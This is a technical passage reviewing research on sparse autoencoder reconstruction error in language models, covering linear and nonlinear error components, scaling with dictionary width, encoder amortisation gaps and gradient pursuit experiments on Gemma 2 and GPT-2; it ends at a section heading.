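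A simple calculation supports their conclusion. Ignoring the mean activation, a reconstruction that was uniformly 10% too short would give an FVU of 0.01, but these SAEs have an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3. A reconstruction can also be shorter than the activation without the latents being too weak. If an SAE combines its active directions so as to minimize the squared error, the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, and by Pythagoras the reconstruction is $\sqrt{1-\text{FVU}}$ times as long as the activation. At an FVU of 0.2 this ratio is 0.89, close to the one they observed.

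The cosine also depends on how the missing features are arranged in activation space. If they were spread evenly, like the random vectors in the synthetic test, the best linear prediction would be a multiple of $\mathbf{x}$ and the cosine would again be 1. If they instead occupy a separate subspace that holds a share $s$ of the activation's squared length, the linear map projects onto that subspace and the cosine is about $\sqrt{s}$. For $s=0.19$, roughly the linear error of a 16,000-latent SAE in layer 20, this gives 0.44. The measured cosine of 0.5 is much closer to 0.44 than to 1, which is some support for the assumption that the linear map mostly picks out directions the SAE has neglected.

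### The nonlinear error hardly changes with width

A falling $R^2$ could mean that the nonlinear error is growing or that the linear error is shrinking around it. The nonlinear FVU tells these apart, and Engels and colleagues computed it for each SAE:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1-R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \hat{\mathbf{x}}+B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}\big)\ \approx\ \text{FVU}\times\big(1-R^2_{\mathbf{e}}\big),$$

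where $R^2_{\mathbf{e}}$ is the share of the error vector that the linear map predicts. The two sides are equal if every $R^2$ is a share of total variance, and only roughly equal if one averages over coordinates, as Engels and colleagues did.

If an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and a linear map predicts 60% of its error, its nonlinear FVU is $0.30\times 0.40=0.12$. For a wider SAE with an FVU of 0.22, the map might predict only 45% of the error, which gives a nonlinear FVU of $0.22\times 0.55\approx 0.12$. The wider SAE has about a quarter less error, but all of the reduction is in the linear part.

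In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across SAE widths at a fixed $L_0$. The widths in layer 20 ranged from 16,000 latents to about a million. Raising $L_0$ lowered the nonlinear FVU. On 100 individual tokens, the linear error also shrank as the SAEs widened, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. The flat average therefore does not seem to come from large gains on some tokens and losses on others.

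Three of the candidate explanations fit a flat line best: a limit on active latents, curved features with dozens of dimensions, and a component that resembles noise. Choosing between them depends on how flat the line is. Engels and colleagues give no slope or margin of error for the nonlinear FVU, so they could easily have missed the 15% drop expected from fifty-dimensional curved features, for instance from 0.13 to 0.11. They would surely have noticed the 56% drop expected from ten-dimensional ones.

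Small differences in $L_0$ make a gradual decline in nonlinear error with width even harder to detect. Gemma Scope offers SAEs only at certain $L_0$ values, so the ones with "an $L_0$ near 60" don't match exactly. In layer 20, the comparison includes an SAE with 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ of about 68, and another with 131,000 latents and an $L_0$ of 62. A higher $L_0$ lowers the nonlinear error, so this difference slightly favors the narrower SAE.

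The total can also stay constant while its parts change. A wider SAE may follow curved features more closely, but its encoder may make more mistakes because it has to choose among more latents with similar directions. These two effects could roughly cancel, even on a single token. Engels and colleagues tested the encoder separately by searching for better combinations of latents, which barely changed the nonlinear error.

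The flat line also comes from just two layers. In layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the SAEs grew. (One sentence in the published paper attributes this decline to $L_0$, but the appendix and the figure captions attribute it to width.) Engels and colleagues call the decline uncertain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at these layers. If it is real, wider SAEs reduce some nonlinear error, and the constant floor occurs only in certain middle layers.

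All of these figures are shares of variance, so a few very strong directions can dominate them. If one direction carries 90% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but loses a third of the remaining variance has an FVU of only about 0.03. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that in the extreme case where all activations lie along a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs can achieve zero error, and two of them can have decoder directions almost perpendicular to each other's. You couldn't tell from a good score which directions such an SAE had learned. Averaging over coordinates reduces the dominance of a strong direction that involves only a few coordinates, but does little when the direction is spread over many.

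### Extending the curves to very wide dictionaries

In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues assumed that the nonlinear FVU would remain constant at any width and fitted a horizontal line to it at 0.122. For the total FVU, they fitted a power law plus a constant, as the OpenAI team had done for GPT-4:

$$\text{FVU}(n)=0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

The constant, 0.186, is similar to the 0.20 that the OpenAI team found with 32 active latents, although the model, the SAEs and the exponent all differ. The horizontal line splits the constant into about 0.122 of nonlinear error, or two-thirds of the total, and 0.064 of linear error that remains even in an infinitely wide SAE. Engels and colleagues call the term that shrinks with width "absent features".

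The table shows what the two fitted curves imply at several widths, with $L_0$ near 60.

| Number of latents | Total FVU | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Nonlinear share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 39% |
| 131,000 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 49% |
| 1 million | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 56% |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 66% |

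On these figures, absent features make up only 15% of the error at a million latents. Reducing their contribution to 0.01 of the variance would take about 47 million latents, and the total FVU would still be almost 0.20. Widening the autoencoder further would therefore be a poor way to explain more of this layer, as Engels and colleagues conclude.

The labels for the two parts of the error depend on the assumption that the nonlinear error stays constant as the SAE gets wider. Nobody identified a set of absent features and measured their variance. If the nonlinear error is constant, any improvement from a wider SAE must come from the linear part, and Engels and colleagues infer that the newly learned features were previously in that part. If the nonlinear error instead declines slowly, some of the error they attribute to absent features would be nonlinear error.

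The 0.064 of remaining linear error is less certain than it looks in the table. A power law with no constant can pass through the same values at 16,000 and at a million latents, and at 131,000 latents it predicts a total FVU of 0.261 instead of 0.251. Engels and colleagues had seven widths to distinguish such curves, and the SAEs did not match exactly in $L_0$. The power law with no constant would fall to the level of the nonlinear error at about a billion latents, leaving no linear error, while the curve with a constant would stay above that level at any width.

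The nonlinear floor is a safer basis for practical forecasts than for claims about the limit of infinite dictionary width. At the rate expected from fifty-dimensional curved features, halving the error would take a dictionary 33 million times wider. Nobody will train an SAE of that size, so the error would be a floor in practice, although in theory it would keep shrinking as the dictionary grew.

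If some linear error persists, widening the sparse dictionary is the wrong way to reduce it. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense channel to the SAE, a linear path that passes a few directions through without requiring sparsity. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (2026), put this kind of path in parallel with two standard SAE designs. They hypothesise that activations contain a dense component in a few dimensions that matters to the model's computation but that a sparse dictionary represents poorly. Such a channel could absorb linear error directly, but it could reduce nonlinear error only by freeing latents that the SAE would otherwise use for the dense component.

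### Repeats on newer models

The measurement is easy to repeat, since it needs only a released SAE, some text and one least-squares fit, but no known work has repeated it on a newer general-purpose collection of SAEs. *Resurrecting the Salmon* applies the same measures to SAEs trained on medical text, but it again uses Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model and Gemma Scope SAEs for comparison.

Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 successor to the original collection, provides suitable SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses these SAEs in every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, and varies both width and $L_0$ to check its results. It studies how well automatic descriptions of latents generalize across languages and rewordings, so it does not separate the part of the error that a linear map can predict from the rest. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable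 Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, judges them by the variance they explain and by how much they change the model's loss. The variance explained gives the total error, but not how much of it a linear map can predict.

A useful replication would compare at least four or five autoencoder widths at closely matched $L_0$ in several layers, and would hold out whole passages when fitting the linear map. It could then estimate how the nonlinear error changes with width, rather than only report that it stays flat. So far, the evidence comes from three models released in 2024, the largest with about nine billion parameters, and the flat trend was found in only one layer in each of two of these models.

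## Testing what the nonlinear error is made of

Engels and colleagues divide SAE error into absent features, error the SAE itself introduces, and a dense component. The dense component includes nonlinear features of the language model, such as onion representations. If these features have a subspace to themselves, they end up in the linear error, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. A nonlinear error that hardly shrinks with width would then not be a sign of nonlinear features. On this reading, an SAE with a million latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B causes more than half of its own error.

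Introduced error can still come from curved features. When an SAE tiles a circle with latents, the error left between neighbouring latents counts as introduced error because the SAE already has latents for the circle. Tests of this model can show whether the nonlinear error looks like a sum of straight features that the SAE has not learned. They are much worse at distinguishing a curved feature that the SAE approximates from a straight feature that it reconstructs badly.

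### How the interpretation changed

Engels and colleagues became more cautious between versions of their paper. In the first, from October 2024, introduced error appears in the abstract, and the main text uses it to explain the regressions. In the revision that covers 329 SAEs, the three-part model is in an appendix and the abstract no longer mentions introduced error. (The journal's listing still has the older abstract, in which Engels and colleagues postulate it as a new type of error.)

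According to the revised main text, SAEs may never be able to learn persistent nonlinear transformations of linear features. On one reading, these transformations belong to the language model, so the nonlinear error would contain something the model represents. Suppose the model has one linear feature for "Alice is speaking" and another for "the statement is true", and also computes whether exactly one of them holds (their exclusive or, XOR). No weighted sum of the two features gives the XOR, but if the model represents the XOR along its own direction, it is also a linear feature. A wider SAE could learn it, and until then a linear map could recover it from the activation. The XOR would leave nonlinear error only if its direction overlapped with the directions of features the SAE has learned.

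### Checking the split on synthetic errors

The three-part model is useful only if the linear split measures its parts correctly. Nobody knows the true features of Gemma 2, so Engels and colleagues tested the split on synthetic activations. They used the reconstructions from a layer-20 SAE with 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ of about 68 as activations, and ran them through the same SAE again. Because each reconstruction is a sum of known directions, they could introduce each kind of error deliberately. They masked some of the latents to simulate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the input to simulate the dense component, and added Gaussian noise to the output to simulate introduced error.

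They then estimated the two kinds of noise as they would for real activations. They used the nonlinear FVU as the estimate of introduced error, and estimated the dense component as the gap between the nonlinear FVU and the level where the total FVU stops falling. The table gives the correlation between each estimate and the amount of noise they had added.

| | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
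|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise in the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

So the method separates the two kinds of error well when the three-part model is true. But the correlations only show that each estimate rises and falls with the true amount. An estimate that was always twice the true amount would score just as well. Engels and colleagues take the 0.14 as a sign that some of the dense component may leak into the nonlinear error. In the first version of their paper, they argue that introduced error exists but say its exact size is uncertain.

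A more serious problem is that the simulation assumes what most needs testing. Gaussian noise in the output is unrelated to the input, so no linear map can predict it. Real introduced error can be partly linear. For example, a straight line explained 31% of the threshold error worked out earlier. The substitute activations also contain no curved features and use only directions that an SAE had learned.

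The method failed on the sums of random directions described earlier, where absent features alone produced nonlinear error. For the layer-20 SAEs, the formula for evenly overlapping features, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the total FVU, gives 0.214 at 16,000 latents, 0.188 at 131,000 and 0.171 at a million.

All three values are above the 0.122 that Engels and colleagues measured, so real features can't overlap as evenly as random ones. But a weaker overlap could account for the whole 0.122. The predicted decline is also small, about 20% over the 64-fold increase in width, only slightly more than could have gone undetected in the measurements. A roughly constant nonlinear error is therefore compatible with a language model that has only straight features and an SAE that makes no mistakes with the features it has learned.

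Engels and colleagues explain the failure by citing *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), where synthetic vectors behaved like real ones only once they matched both the sparsity and the cosine similarities of real latents. That study measured how a language model's output responds to perturbations, not linear predictability. It gives good reason to distrust random vectors, but no reason to think that the features SAEs miss are as well separated as the ones they find.

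### Predicting the length of each part

One test on real errors reuses the regression that predicts a squared length from the activation. This regression should work well for sums of nearly perpendicular straight features. Engels and colleagues checked this on the reconstructions of an SAE with 131,000 latents. The regression's weight on each latent's direction was close to that latent's average activation, as expected from their derivation.

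Engels and colleagues then ran the regression on the activation, the reconstruction, the SAE error and the two parts of the error, first for the SAEs in layer 20 and then, in the revision, for all 329. The squared length of the activation was almost perfectly predictable, while that of the nonlinear error was notably less predictable than those of the other vectors. They conclude that the nonlinear error contains a smaller proportion of straight features that the SAE has yet to learn.

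The low score fits that conclusion, but it isn't evidence for introduced error over curved features, because both can produce low scores. In the threshold example, where the SAE drops a straight feature whenever its strength is below 0.3, the feature's strength predicts only 18% of the variance in the squared error. For an always-present circle that the SAE tiles evenly, a linear map predicts none of that variance, because the error has the same pattern in every patch.

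The activation's high score isn't strong evidence against curved features either, although Engels and colleagues call it reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. A circle centred on zero that appears on only some inputs would fail the test, because the points on opposite sides cancel out. But if the model also had a direction for "this is a weekday", that direction alone would predict the circle's contribution perfectly. A few very strong directions could also produce a high score regardless of the rest of the activation.

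### Training new autoencoders on each part

If the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error, it should be easier for a new SAE to learn. Engels and colleagues tested this on a layer-20 SAE with 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ near 60, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. They trained one new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error reached about 0.59.

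The new SAE explained 41% of the nonlinear error and 46% of the linear error. This difference is small but in the expected direction. It is slightly more impressive under the paper's model, because the linear error should also contain the dense component, which is hard for an SAE to learn. Still, the SAE explained much of the nonlinear error, and structureless noise would probably have been much harder to explain. If an SAE has 16,000 latents and 60 of them are active, even the best choice of latents for each input captures only about a quarter of the variance of noise spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions. Real errors are not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the nonlinear error has structure that a sparse dictionary can capture.

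The second SAE captures 41% of a nonlinear error of 0.122, or 0.05 of the activation variance, while making the original SAE 64 times wider removes almost none of the nonlinear error. The second SAE adds active latents of its own, and its encoder works on a remainder from which the strongest features are already gone, so either the limit on active latents or encoder errors could explain the result. Tiled curves could also explain it, since the error within each patch lies roughly along the curve's tangent, and the second SAE could assign latents to that direction.

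Engels and colleagues also compared how easy the new latents were to interpret. They showed Llama 3.1 70B texts that strongly activated a latent and had it write an explanation, then predict from that explanation alone whether the latent would be active on other texts. They tested 1,000 random latents from each SAE, using seven examples from each tenth of the latent's activation range and 50 examples on which it was inactive. Latents from the nonlinear error scored about five percentage points lower across the whole range.

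Even a high score would not show that the nonlinear error contains features the original SAE missed. If that SAE reproduced a profanity feature in a slightly wrong direction, it would leave an error on every profane text. A new latent trained on this error would activate on the same texts, and a judge would correctly label it "profanity".

### What each part does to the model's predictions

Part of the error might be large but irrelevant to the language model. To find out, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation during the model's forward pass with the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error:

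$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}+(B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}) \quad\text{or}\quad \hat{\mathbf{x}}+\mathbf{r}.$$

Replacing the original activation with the reconstruction alone increases the model's loss. Adding back both the linear and nonlinear error would restore the activation and remove the whole increase. Each part by itself removed roughly as much of the increase as one would expect from its length or from the share of the variance it restores, though the linear error perhaps removed slightly more.

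The nonlinear error therefore matters to the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size. This result gives little evidence about where the error comes from. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ moves the reconstruction closer to the true activation, which should improve predictions whether $\mathbf{r}$ contains curved features or corrects the SAE's own mistakes.

The size of the nonlinear error also helped slightly in predicting which tokens a larger SAE would reconstruct badly. Adding its squared length to the smaller SAE's total squared error reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%. Engels and colleagues expected this improvement if introduced error persists as SAEs grow. But any component that stays constant with width would also help, including finely curved features and noise.

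### Predicting the error from earlier parts of the model

The residual stream after layer 20 is the residual stream after layer 19 plus the outputs of layer 20's attention block and MLP. Gemma Scope has a separate SAE for each of these. Engels and colleagues tested whether the outputs of these SAEs could predict the error of the SAE on layer 20's residual stream, using SAEs with 16,000 latents and an $L_0$ near 60. These outputs explained at most about 10% of the total error.

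That helps trace how features affect one another across layers because it shrinks the unexplained terms, but it is weak evidence about what the error contains. Neighbouring residual streams are very similar, and SAEs of the same design probably lose much the same information from both, so the SAE for layer 19 may capture little that its neighbour misses.

The SAE's reconstruction linearly predicts 50% of the nonlinear error, but much of this is because the nonlinear error is a component of the reconstruction. The reconstruction has roughly 0.7 to 0.8 of the variance of the activation, and the nonlinear error has 0.122. If the ratio of these variances were the same in every direction, a linear map would predict about 16% of the nonlinear error. The figure can rise to 50%, without any further relationship between the two, if the nonlinear error is larger relative to the reconstruction in some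 directions than in others. The result therefore doesn't show that the SAE's output contains information about missing features.

### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

Other researchers had studied how SAE errors affect a language model without splitting them into linear and nonlinear parts. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points as far from the original activations as the reconstructions were. He measured how much each replacement changed the next-token probabilities using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

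Across 2 million tokens, replacing residual stream activations with their reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing them with random points did. Rescaling the original activation to the length of the reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage did not cause this gap. The gap remained when only one token was changed, so it did not depend on errors building up across a text. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

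Gurnee's possible explanations include families of related features that lie on a manifold, fundamentally nonlinear features, undertrained SAEs, and a bad baseline. A random perturbation would be a bad baseline if, for example, real activations occupied only half of the available dimensions and the model ignored the rest, because much of the perturbation's length would then lie in the ignored dimensions.

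A reader of the post suggested that the gap might even be a sign of good SAEs. Later layers read activations along certain directions and may filter out small disturbances. A random vector is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so it changes each reading very little. An SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong strengths concentrates its error on a few readings and does more damage. Gurnee found the argument sensible but thought the truth was more complicated, because the harm from both SAE errors and random perturbations varied a lot.

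Later work mostly supports the bad-baseline explanation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it in a random direction. SAE errors no longer looked unusual when compared with movements of this kind. But this baseline was also flawed. The direction was calculated by subtracting the original activation, so moving along it also weakens whatever the original activation represented, as Lee (2024) explains in a forum summary of later experiments. Heimersheim and Mendel's report now includes a note from September 2024 expressing less confidence in the result.

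In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replaced this baseline with directions that don't use the original activation. With the new baseline too, the KL divergence for SAE errors was no longer pathologically high. In the forum version, they add that SAE latent directions could have a larger or smaller effect than the new baseline, depending on the type of SAE and its $L_0$. The idea that feature directions are especially sensitive may therefore hold for some SAEs and not for others.

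With the better baseline, SAE errors harm GPT-2 about as much as other realistic perturbations of the same size, so there is no excess harm to attribute to curved features. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error raise Gemma's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

### Removing the errors from a grammar task

Average harm could still hide errors that are essential to a particular computation. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, studied how Gemma 2 2B chooses the verb in phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the continuation has to agree with "girls". They used a method that treats the active latents and the SAE error at each layer as separate components of the computation. To score a set of components $C$, they replaced everything outside it with its average value and calculated the faithfulness

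$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen components do as well as the full model. Because the ratio becomes erratic when the model is unsure of the answer, they kept only the 16,433 of about 50,500 prompts on which it was confident.

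They then replaced the SAE errors of the residual stream at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two, which lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Next, they kept the errors at their averages and restored selected SAE latents in later layers to their original values. Restoring only the most important latent in layer 18, which tracks plural subjects, did not improve faithfulness. Restoring the top 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment. When they used layers 16 to 21, restoring as few as three latents recovered faithfulness fully.

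The errors in the middle layers therefore seem to matter mainly because the model needs them to compute latents that appear a few layers later. When the researchers removed errors from only four neighbouring layers at a time, removing them from layers 14 to 17 had the largest effect, and removing them from layer 18 onwards had little effect. They suggest that cross-layer superposition may explain this: the model may build a feature gradually over several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer may detect it only when it is complete.

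They also consider a simpler explanation, that the errors contain intermediate features the SAEs failed to learn. They find it odd that about 12 SAEs in a row would miss features for something as common as verb agreement. But a common feature can still have too little variance to justify a latent. Neither explanation requires curved features. The researchers also caution that models can compensate for damage, which makes such experiments hard to interpret.

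In the same work, Hua tested whether SAE errors contain logical combinations of features, one example of the nonlinear transformations that Engels and colleagues mention. He used sentences in which Alice or Bob makes a true or false claim about a city, and trained linear classifiers to detect XORs, such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the claim is true" holds. These classifiers worked better on the SAE error than on the reconstruction, but so did classifiers for the simple features, which suggested a problem with the training. When he tested a wider range of concepts with a more reliable fitting method, the classifiers improved everywhere and did best on the original activation. He considers the results inconclusive.

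A reader objected that the grammar experiments had not separated linear from nonlinear error. If only the nonlinear error mattered, the reason might just be that removing it gives later layers an unfamiliar input, so they fail to compute their usual features. If the linear error mattered, it might contain intermediate representations that have several dimensions but small magnitude. Learning these would take an SAE several latents and bring little benefit.

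Kutsyk thought the first possibility was plausible but said it didn't easily explain another result. Replacing the SAE errors with errors from a prompt that needs the other verb form made the model favour that form, so the errors seemed to contain information about the prompt. The reader agreed that this result made the dull explanation much weaker, though a combination of the two was still possible.

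But the error can contain information about the prompt even if the SAE didn't miss any features. If an SAE represents "plural subject" 10% too weakly, the missing 10% is in the error, and swapping in the error from a singular prompt pushes the model towards the singular. The same would happen with a curved feature that the SAE tiles too coarsely. Repeating the experiment with $B\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{r}$ removed separately would at least show which part of the error verb agreement depends on. Both the SAEs and the prompts are public, but there is no known result from such a test.

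## Whether a better encoder removes the nonlinear error

An SAE can have all the right directions and still reconstruct an activation badly, because its encoder computes which latents to activate, and how strongly, in a single pass and can get this wrong. If these mistakes cause the nonlinear error, a better encoder should remove it without any change to the dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 by using a search to choose the latents and their strengths, and the nonlinear error barely changed. This doesn't fully rule out encoder mistakes as the cause, partly because the search can also miss the best choice.

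### Why one pass can miss the best code

Take a fixed dictionary with directions $\mathbf{w}_i$ of length 1. Suppose the best code for an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is the one that minimises the squared error plus an $L_1$ penalty of $2\lambda\sum_i h_i$, with no negative strengths. Ignoring the decoder's offset, the best strength of each latent satisfies

$$h_i=\max\Big(0,\ \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}-\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,h_j-\lambda\Big).$$

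Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general version of this condition. The first term measures how far the activation extends along the latent's own direction. The sum subtracts the part of that measurement that comes from other active latents with overlapping directions. An ordinary encoder can compute the first term and the constant but not the sum, because it would first need to know the strengths of the other latents. Training can adjust the encoder's weights to correct for overlaps on average, but not for the particular latents active on each input.

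The amortisation gap is the loss from using the encoder's code instead of the best code an unrestricted search could find. In statistics, amortising means training a network to give answers that would otherwise need a separate optimisation for every input.

An example with three straight features in a plane shows how the gap produces nonlinear error. Their directions are 120° apart. Half of the inputs activate one feature and half activate two, always with strength 1. Suppose the encoder has no offset and reads each feature along its own direction. A feature that is active alone gives a reading of 1, but two active features reduce each other's readings to 0.5. Multiplying all readings by 1.2 minimizes the overall error, making single features 20% too strong and pairs 40% too weak. The FVU is then 0.10, and 90% of the error is nonlinear. The best code would have no error, using the same three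 directions and no extra active latents.

Latents in a real SAE usually overlap much less. If 60 equally strong latents had random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, reading each along its own direction would produce an error of about $60/3{,}584$, or 1.7% of the activation's squared length. The nonlinear error in layer 20 is about 12% of the variance. The encoder could cause most of it only by making much larger mistakes than this, for example among groups of latents with similar directions.

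### A proof that the gap exists

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an encoder of this kind cannot close the gap completely. They assume $N$ features, of which any $K$ can be active at once, with $K$ at least 2. A linear map compresses these features into $M$ dimensions, where

$$K\log\frac{N}{K}\ \le\ M\ <\ N .$$

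The map must also have the restricted isometry property, which means it roughly preserves the length of every sparse combination of features. Under these conditions, compressed sensing theory guarantees that a search can recover the active features and their strengths, apart from their signs. According to the theorem, one linear map followed by a ReLU cannot recover them for every input.

The proof assumes that the encoder succeeds and derives a contradiction. When only feature 1 is active, latent 1 must equal that feature's strength. When feature 2 is also active, latent 1 must stay the same, but the linear part of the encoder outputs the sum of what it would output for each feature alone. Feature 2 must therefore contribute nothing to latent 1. The same is true of every pair, so each feature contributes only to its own latent. The linear part would then have to produce $N$ independent outputs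 from a vector with $M$ dimensions, which is impossible when $M$ is smaller than $N$. The argument also applies to JumpReLU, which likewise leaves the values of active latents unchanged.

The theorem concerns exact recovery in the worst case and does not set a minimum gap for typical inputs. In the plane example, a JumpReLU encoder with an offset can make the error arbitrarily small. Because the strengths are always 1, the encoder can give every latent a value very close to 1 and use the small remaining differences only to decide which latents pass the threshold. O'Neill and colleagues note that, according to earlier theorems, one-pass encoders recover most randomly drawn codes when their weights start close to the true dictionary. The worst-case theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

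It is uncertain how well the assumptions fit a real SAE. For a million latents with 60 active, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 590, so 3,584 dimensions seem to be more than enough. But a dictionary with many nearly identical directions lacks the restricted isometry property, so even a perfect search may not identify which latents were active. Dorrell notes that an ordinary encoder does find the best code in two cases, when all the directions are perpendicular and when no two have a positive dot product. The second case allows at most twice as many latents as dimensions. For Gemma 2 9B that is 7,168, less than half the width of the narrowest SAE in the comparison.

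### Stronger encoders on synthetic data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues tested how much the gap matters on vectors generated from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. They matched each true feature to a latent, then scored each method by the average correlation between the true and recovered strengths.

In the first experiment, the encoders were trained to predict the true strengths. An MLP encoder with 1,024 hidden units reached a correlation about 0.1 higher than the SAE's one-layer encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. In the second experiment, the decoder was fixed to the true directions and the encoders were trained on reconstruction alone. The MLP again scored higher than the SAE, this time by almost 10%, and a search that started from the SAE's code and improved it on each input scored highest.

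When the methods also had to learn the directions, the search lost this advantage. It recovered the strengths about as well as the SAE's encoder did when using the SAE's dictionary. Sparse coding, an older method that optimises the codes and the dictionary together, scored over 10% higher than both. In this test, at least, using a better encoder after training did not make up for the poor dictionary learned with a weak one.

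They also trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents and 406 million tokens of text.

| Encoder | Squared error (normalised) | Active latents per token | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Repeated search, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

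The interpretability score measures how well GPT-4o could use a written description of a latent to predict where it would be active. The MLP had 10% less error and 13% fewer active latents than the ordinary encoder, but twice as many of its latents never activated. The search had more error but used about half as many latents, counting only those with strengths above a small cutoff. The researchers say they had not tuned the search for this scale.

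The 10% improvement is modest, and it doesn't measure the amortisation gap alone, because each method learned its own dictionary. Training also used an $L_1$ penalty, so some of the error may be shrinkage. The researchers did not split the error into linear and nonlinear parts, and they left TopK and JumpReLU SAEs to future work.

### Gradient pursuit on a frozen dictionary

Engels and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They kept the decoders of the layer-20 Gemma Scope SAEs with an $L_0$ near 60 and replaced only the encoders, using a search algorithm called gradient pursuit. In its usual form for SAEs, the algorithm starts with no active latents and a remainder $\mathbf{r}$ equal to the activation minus the decoder's offset. It then repeats four steps:

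1. Compute $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}$ for every latent and add the one with the largest value to the active set.
2. For every latent in the active set, take $g_i=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}$ as the direction in which to change its strength. Together, these changes move the reconstruction along $\mathbf{c}=\sum_i g_i\mathbf{w}_i$.
3. Choose the step size that leaves the smallest remainder, $\alpha=\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{c}\,/\,\|\mathbf{c}\|^2$.
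4. Add $\alpha g_i$ to each active strength, set any negative strengths to zero, and recompute the remainder.

Gradient pursuit adds latents one at a time, choosing each to fit what the earlier ones leave unexplained, and it can still adjust the strengths of the earlier ones. Engels and colleagues had it use as many latents on each token as the original encoder did.

The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear FVU stayed almost constant at every width. Engels and colleagues do not specify whether the reduction is relative or absolute. If it is relative, the total falls from about 0.31 to 0.30 for the SAE with 16,000 latents. The same proportional fall in the nonlinear FVU would take it from 0.122 to about 0.117, which would be easy to miss on a graph. If the reduction is 3 to 5 percentage points, it removes at least a tenth of the total error and must come almost entirely from the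 linear part.

They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Uniform shrinkage of 10% would account for 3 to 5% of the total FVU, which fits the relative reading. But low-norm reconstructions alone don't show that the latents are too weak.

On either reading, this is the best evidence against the encoder as the main source of the nonlinear error. But gradient pursuit gives only a lower bound on the amortisation gap, because it never replaces a badly chosen latent and its strengths may still be wrong when it stops. In the plane example, when two features are active, it picks the correct two latents but gives them strengths of 0.5 and 0.75 instead of 1 and 1. The average FVU falls only from 0.10 to 0.094, although the best code has no error. Directions 120° apart are an extreme case, but similar failures could occur among latents with strongly overlapping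 directions. Nobody can check every set of 60 latents out of a million, but trying several search algorithms on the same tokens would show how much the result depends on gradient pursuit.

Fixing the number of active latents separates the encoder's errors from error caused by the sparsity limit, but it doesn't test the effect of the limit. Using fewer latents on easy tokens and more on harder ones might also reduce the error at the same average $L_0$, but gradient pursuit couldn't do this.

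Freezing the dictionary limits what a better encoder can achieve, because the decoder learned its directions while compensating for the original encoder's mistakes. In the synthetic test, the search could achieve almost no improvement with such a dictionary. In Gemma, the second SAE that explained 41% of the nonlinear error had new directions and additional active latents, while gradient pursuit used the original directions with no additional active latents. The nonlinear error therefore seems to depend more on the dictionary or the number of active latents than on how well the encoder uses them.

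### Dictionaries trained with a sequential encoder

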